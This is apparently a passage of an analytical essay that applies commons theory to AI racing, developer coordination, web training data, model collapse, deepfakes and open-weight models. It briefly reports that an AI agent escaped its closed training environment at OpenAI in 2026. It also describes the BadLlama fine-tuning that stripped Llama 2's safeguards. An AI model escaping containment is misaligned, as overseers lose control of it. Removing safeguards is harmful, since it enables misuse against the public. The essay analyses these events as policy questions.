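Barnett accepted that competition speeds up AI but doubted that the resulting pace was much faster than society should want. He proposed a good test of whether companies are trapped, which is whether they lobby for rules that would slow everybody down while going as fast as they can themselves. In 2025 he knew of no such lobbying. There has been some since. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to pace AI development. Anthropic's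 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* refers to a similar call by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

This is evidence for Shulman's side by Barnett's own test, but it is not conclusive. A public appeal requires little sacrifice, and companies in the lead might like rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

### Research and restraint

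Policy writers often describe AI safety as a global public good. The fullest treatment is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025), an Oxford report with contributors from China, Europe and the United States. It compares safety to a stable climate and the eradication of disease. A company that makes its AI safer pays the whole cost, but the benefits go to everyone, including companies and countries that paid nothing. So each company and country has a reason to free ride, and the world gets too little safety. A powerful state might gain enough from safety to pay for it alone, although doing so without consulting others could make the AI race worse.

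Blomquist and colleagues identify a difficulty that arises with AI safety but not with a stable climate. Some safety work also makes AI more capable, and some requires advanced AI to carry out. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Sharing such a method helps others make their AI safer, but it may also help them catch up or give them military capabilities. This is a good reason not to assume that all safety research should be free to everyone, even if most of it should be.

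The word "safety" also covers both knowledge and restraint. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect whether a model is deceiving its users, the others can use it too. The benefit of restraint, however, depends mostly on the least careful developer. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this kind of good with an island where each landowner builds a section of the sea wall, and the sea comes in at the lowest section however high the others are.

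A rich company can pay for safety research that every developer uses, but its own caution cannot make up for another developer's carelessness. Suppose five developers run independent risks of causing a global catastrophe. Four have a 1 percent chance each and the fifth has a 20 percent chance, which makes the total risk about 23 percent. If the four careful developers eliminated their own risks, the total would fall only to 20 percent. If the fifth instead reduced its risk to 1 percent, the total would fall to about 5 percent.

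Restraint also gets harder as more developers join. In the earlier game with *p* at 0.3, a developer needed to be two-thirds sure that its single rival would be careful, so being 90 percent sure was plenty. If the payoffs stay the same with four rivals, the developer needs to be two-thirds sure that all four will be careful. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all four are is only 65.6 percent, just under what is needed.

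Safety research is thus close to a true public good, while the problem of restraint is more like the polluted river in Hardin's essay. Each developer keeps most of the profit from its work but adds some danger to a world that can absorb only so much. Funding more safety research would not remove the incentive to add that danger, so developers would also need limits on what they do.

### Ostrom's principles and the leading developers

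Ostrom found that people who share a resource can often agree on such limits and enforce them. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, suspects that AI developers could too. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and thinks four such powerful people could probably arrange a pause if they decided on one together. The leader of China would also have to agree, but she sees no reason to assume he can't be persuaded.

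The small number of companies is an advantage, and some of them talk to one another. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI's policy chief as saying in September that the discussions had been going on for several weeks. But Ostrom's communities also knew who their members were and could keep others out. AI companies cannot stop a new competitor from catching up while they hold back, and people can download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and run them without any company's permission.

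International boundaries are harder still. Shulman argues that a pause by the United States alone would narrow its lead over China and leave less time for safety work when it mattered most. He would prefer an international agreement under which governments restrain their own companies. One reader replied that China might also slow down, particularly if it depends on copying American models. Shulman thought this was partly true but still expected the gap to close.

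**Boundaries around the resource.** AI developers have no agreed way to say when a model is too capable, whereas a village can usually say where its forest ends. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) could become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

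A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. The measure applies to a model after its first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text. Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores a few days earlier and proposed that companies commit to common limits.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he had reservations about a limit based on this one. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit based on it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Fisheries have had similar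 trouble when they limited the number of boats and fishers bought bigger ones.

**Monitoring.** Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. But in the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers take more risk when they know one another's capabilities, so sharing these scores without a binding limit could make the race worse.

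Outside inspectors can check safety without revealing everything to rivals, though the arrangement in 2026 left much to the discretion of the company being inspected. The evaluation organisation METR had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid accelerating other developers. Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

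This is promising, but it does not yet match the successful communities Ostrom studied, where monitors were usually users of the resource or answered to those users. An inspector whom Anthropic admits, and whose report Anthropic can redact, does not answer to OpenAI or Google, the companies that would need reassurance before they slowed down.

**Sanctions.** According to Constantin, OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. As it stands, the proposal is an agreement without enforcement. Groups in Ostrom's experiments often kept such agreements, but they had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

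Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate their models, restrict the models' access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can match a fine to the offence, much as Ostrom's communities did. But a company that expects to fail if it falls behind may think 3 percent is worth paying, so losing access to the European market is probably the stronger threat. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover some of the most dangerous work.

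**A say in the rules.** Developers are at least beginning to argue in public about what the rules should be, as in Kaplan's reply. Government support would help too, because without it an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may conflict with antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from colluding against their customers. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, called for complementary national and international standards with common measurements and incident reporting.

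The American nuclear power industry is an encouraging precedent. Its operators inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which observers generally rate above Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose meaningful penalties. Combining users' own rules with state backing also fits Ostrom's seventh and eighth principles.

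### People outside the agreement

The villagers Ostrom studied suffered when their own forest failed. Most people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe do not run an AI company and would have no vote in an agreement among companies. Constantin notes that OpenAI wants society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but companies themselves would agree to the limits OpenAI proposes.

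Full cooperation among developers would not solve this. Suppose that in the earlier game joint rushing earned each developer 4 instead of 3, perhaps because products reached the market sooner. Two developers that trusted each other completely would then agree to rush whenever *p* was below 0.1, since the extra profit would exceed their own expected loss. The number of other people the catastrophe harmed would not affect their decision. Those people need a government to represent them, and people not yet born cannot sue or vote.

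Ostrom's communities could also recover from mistakes. A herder who took too much faced a small penalty, and the village could change a bad rule the next year. No one can learn from human extinction or impose a larger penalty after it. Developers and governments would therefore have to penalize earlier, smaller failures, such as skipping a test, hiding an incident or crossing an agreed limit without adequate safeguards.

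OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The episode is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back without being forced to. OpenAI uses it to argue for shared rules, so that careful companies do not fall behind.

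## Training data, online knowledge and public information as commons

Cows use up the grass in a shared pasture, but AI companies can copy a web page without using it up, so it is not obvious how training data could suffer a tragedy of the commons. Ostrom and the librarian Charlotte Hess studied a general form of this puzzle when journals and archives were moving online. *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2005) divides shared knowledge into ideas, artifacts and facilities. Ideas are public goods, but people have to write the artifacts, such as articles and web pages, and run the facilities that store them, such as archives and networks. The labour, money and willingness to contribute that this requires can all run short.

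Hess and Ostrom thought that readers do an archive no harm and improve it by using it. The free riders are the researchers who are expected to deposit their papers and do not. Hess and Ostrom listed three kinds of damage that matter here: enclosure, when someone restricts what used to be open; pollution, such as spam; and depletion, when information is withdrawn. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the comparison between knowledge and natural commons but insists that the two are also fundamentally different. This warning is useful because much of the damage online comes from people closing a resource or no longer adding to it, and little comes from overuse.

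### Websites that close to AI crawlers

The data commons is the publicly accessible web content that developers use to train AI models. They collect it with crawlers, programs that follow links and download pages. A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a text file called robots.txt, but the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. European law gives such requests some force by letting developers mine public text only if the rightholder has not opted out in machine-readable form.

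In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) at the Data Provenance Initiative measured how quickly owners were using this option. They tracked the rules of 14,000 web domains behind three large training datasets from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, sites that fully barred at least one major AI or archiving organisation supplied about 1 percent of the text in the datasets. By April 2024 they supplied 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and for news sites it reached nearly 45 percent.

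These figures overstate how much text was closed to all crawlers, because a site counted as closed if it barred even one. Among the largest sources in one dataset, sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9 percent of the text, while those that barred Meta held 4.1 percent.

More recent counts suggest that the most popular websites are more likely than others to restrict AI training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 25.2 percent of the thousand most visited sites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 10.6 percent of the top million. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million ordinary sites in five countries in October 2026 and found that only 0.70 percent of the German sites and 3.82 percent of the Czech ones opted out of AI training.

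Many of those owners may never have made a choice. Lawenda attributes 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs to the default settings of platforms and hosting companies. The opt-out appeared on 60 to 95 percent of a company's sites when the company turned it on by default, but on at most 2.1 percent when owners had to turn it on themselves. Opt-out rates are therefore poor evidence of what site owners want, and a few platforms could open or close large parts of a national web.

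The text that stays open to AI crawlers may also be less reliable. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. They did not test whether this difference makes models less accurate, and developers can still buy news or filter out unreliable sources.

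### Obedience and payment

Some crawlers obey requests in robots.txt more often than others. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, put increasingly strict rules on a busy university website, each for two weeks. On average, bots complied 62 percent of the time with a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, but 26 percent with a complete ban. The crawlers that identified themselves as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot obeyed the ban completely, while ByteDance's crawler almost never did. The study covered one website, and a bot can give a false name, so the results are only a rough guide to each company's conduct.

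Crawling can also use up a site's capacity to serve pages, even though copying a text does not use up the text. Kim and colleagues cite accounts of sites that went offline under thousands of requests from AI crawlers. This capacity is scarce and resembles a shared pasture.

Some website owners now enforce their wishes through Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. In July 2025 it began blocking AI training crawlers on new domains unless the owner chose otherwise. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They argue that blocking created scarcity and gave publishers something to bargain with. All three write for Cloudflare, which sells these controls, but they concede that licences are unlikely to replace all the income publishers are losing as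 fewer readers visit.

Payment might persuade publishers to keep producing good work, which is the usual argument for enclosing a commons. But it also favours companies that can afford licences over universities and small developers. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that closing the web would harm academic and non-commercial research too. The design of robots.txt adds to the problem because an owner cannot use the file to state a price or to allow a crawler for one purpose and refuse it for another, as *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access, explains.

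Publishers' worries about AI companies have already hurt web archives. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps old copies of web pages, and some publishers fear that AI companies will use it to take content they cannot take from the publishers directly. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* reports that the New York Times began a "hard block" in late 2025. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* shows that the practice has spread to local news, and quotes a local editor who relies on the Archive for articles from newspapers that no longer exist.

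The publishers' fear has some basis, since a 2023 Washington Post analysis found the Archive's data in major AI training datasets. But a publisher that blocks the Archive protects its own licensing income, while future readers bear most of the loss. *Consent in Crisis* relied on the Wayback Machine for its history of robots.txt files, so blocking the Archive also makes it harder to measure how websites are restricting access to their content.

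### Questions that nobody posts

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. Its archive helped programmers for years and also helped train the AI models that now compete with it. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets a quick answer, but the exchange stays private, so the next person with the same problem cannot find it. The old answers remain available, but the supply of new ones can run out.

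*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compares activity on Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. To separate ChatGPT's effect from general trends, it uses as a baseline Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. It estimates that weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell 16 percent relative to these forums. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024 raises the estimate to a 25 percent fall within six months of the release.

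The comparison cannot rule out causes specific to Stack Overflow. The site was losing activity before ChatGPT, many users disliked its strict moderation, and within days of ChatGPT's release it banned AI-written answers, which may have removed some posts. But the fall was larger for programming languages on which ChatGPT had more training data, which a general dislike of the moderators would not easily explain.

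How much the public lost depends on which posts disappeared. If people only stopped asking questions that the archive already answered, the loss was small. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites research on an online knowledge-sharing platform where the remaining questions became more complex, which is consistent with this explanation. The 2024 paper by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues provides evidence against it, since experienced users reduced their posting about as much as beginners and the average quality of posts did not rise.

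Stack Overflow has since shrunk much further. Users asked around 200,000 questions a month in the mid-2010s and a few thousand by the end of 2025. Researchers were still studying such declines in September 2026, as in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. Other communities may do better. *Beyond Code* also reports that Burtch and colleagues found ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, perhaps because people go to Reddit for company as well as for answers.

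### Training on the output of earlier models

As people post less and AI models write more, new models learn partly from the output of old ones. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can result when this continues over generations of models.

Suppose real data follow a bell curve with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Someone draws 100 samples, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 samples from that curve and repeats. The fit takes the average of the samples and measures their spread around it. Because that average lies in the middle of those particular samples, the measured variance comes out 1 percent too small on average. After 100 generations the expected variance is

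0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A typical run ends even lower, near 0.13, because a few runs in which the curve happens to widen pull up the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the 1 percent bias, but a typical run still falls to about 0.36 because gains and losses multiply. A 20 percent loss followed by a 20 percent gain, for example, leaves only 96 percent. Rare values disappear first, because if none turns up among the 100 samples, the next curve makes them rarer still. In text, the equivalent of these values would be unusual words and little-known facts.

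The result changes greatly if some real data remain, as the same calculation shows.

| Data used for each new curve | Expected variance |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the previous curve | 0.37 after 100 generations, then towards 0 |
| 99 from the previous curve and 1 new real sample | Settles at about 0.66 |
| 90 from the previous curve and 10 new real samples | Settles at about 0.95 |
| Every sample from every generation so far | Stays above 0.98 |

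The method in the last row needs no new real data after the first generation. Each new batch of 100 is added to all the earlier data, so it makes up a smaller share of the total and its errors have less effect.

This difference explains most of the disagreement between the two best-known papers on the subject. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues replaced the old data in each generation. A language model that began with a passage about church architecture ended by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the old data and added the new. Errors stayed bounded in their mathematical model, and their language and image models did not collapse.

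Later work qualifies the reassuring result. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in a kind of model widely used to make images, errors kept building up when 10 percent of each round's data was new and real. The bell curve did well with that share, but it is simpler to learn, and its only errors come from sampling.

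*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, while *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because researchers have used "collapse" both for models that become useless and for models that are still useful but worse than those trained only on real data.

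Old pages on the real web mostly survive as new ones accumulate, and developers can filter what they use. AI models have also kept improving quickly as AI text has spread, so an imminent collapse of the leading models looks unlikely. The commons problem is that anyone can publish machine-written pages cheaply and leave everybody else to filter them out, much like dumping waste in Hardin's river. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by AI text, created AI-written sites for comparison but kept them off the public web so that they would not end up in future training data.

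### Trust in what people read and see

The epistemic commons is the shared stock of information, and of trust in it, that people use to find out what is true. AI-written text now makes up much of what enters it. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of new English-language articles in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That may be too high for the web as a whole. AI-text detectors make mistakes, and Common Crawl leaves out sites that block its crawler, which reputable publishers often do. AI-written text can also be accurate, so its share is at best a loose measure of how polluted the commons is.

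Deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI, threaten the commons because people may believe them or may stop believing real recordings. Experiments only partly support the first fear. In *Political Deepfakes Are As Credible As Other Fake Media And (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger presented Americans with invented scandals about a politician. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake video believed it, but the same scandals were about as convincing in text or audio.

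There is better evidence for the second fear. Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showed British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more of them uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain tended to trust news on social media less. Warnings about deepfakes can do similar damage. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that they made people doubt genuine political videos without making them better at spotting fakes.

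A politician caught on camera might exploit this doubt by calling the recording fake, and the benefit is known as the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested such denials on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend*. Denials won back some support when the scandal was reported in text but generally failed when there was video, so people at the time still trusted video enough to treat it as evidence. All of these experiments used older fakes or none, so they may understate the danger now that fakes are much easier to make and harder to detect.

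This is again the incentive Hardin described. A liar who escapes a scandal gets the whole benefit but slightly weakens everyone's trust in recordings, including ones that could clear an innocent person.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models look like the opposite of enclosure, since anyone can copy the trained parameters, or weights, without leaving less for others. Researchers can study them, small companies can adapt them, and users do not depend on a company's prices or decisions. BLOOM is perhaps the clearest example of a model built as a shared resource. An international group of researchers trained this multilingual model on a public supercomputer and released it in 2022.

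Downloading a model does not give people a say in how it was made. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes open access from a governed commons, much as Ostrom did with pastures. A company can publish a model's weights while keeping the training data secret and owning the only computers able to produce the next version.

The safety objection to releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a dangerous fault, watch for misuse and cut off a user. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this for copies already downloaded. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

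Defenders reply that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines and other tools. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues that found thin evidence of marginal risk for the most commonly cited misuses. Marginal risk is a fair test, but the result depends on the model, so a finding about the models of 2024 is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

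The two sides agree on more than it may seem, because a model that helps nobody do serious harm is a good one to share. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, releasing it brings the developer prestige and customers, while the public bears most of the danger. Once the developer has released the weights, it cannot exclude or penalise dangerous users, so any testing has to happen before release.

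### Trusts, cooperatives and free riders

Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy covers the ways communities hold data, computing power, models and other AI resources in common. In a data trust, people hand control of their data to a trustee who is legally bound to act in their interest. If several trusts offered different terms, people could choose among them and leave one they disliked. A data cooperative works more like a credit union. Members own it, vote on its rules and share what it earns from their data.

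Both could bargain with an AI company on behalf of people whose individual data are worth almost nothing. Unlike robots.txt, they also have a defined membership and a way to change the rules. Some communities also need the power to refuse access to their data. Under the CARE principles for Indigenous data, a people should collectively control data about itself, even where open access would help outsiders. Mozilla's Common Voice, by contrast, collects recordings from volunteers in many languages and makes them available to everyone.

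Garrido-Merchán identifies free riding as a persistent weakness of these arrangements. Well-funded companies are best placed to profit from an open dataset or software library but often contribute least to its upkeep. A community can shame these companies or, where it controls access, exclude them, but it has few milder penalties. Share-alike licences, which require people who build on a resource to share their own work on the same terms, are meant to turn users into contributors. It is still uncertain how well anyone can enforce these licences.

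Trusts and cooperatives face the same difficulty at an earlier stage. Hess and Ostrom pointed out in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003) that making rules and monitoring them are themselves public goods, so people can leave that work to others too. If a cooperative persuades AI companies to pay for new writing, authors outside it may get better terms without paying for the negotiations. If enough authors stay outside, an AI company can train on their work and has less reason to pay the cooperative.
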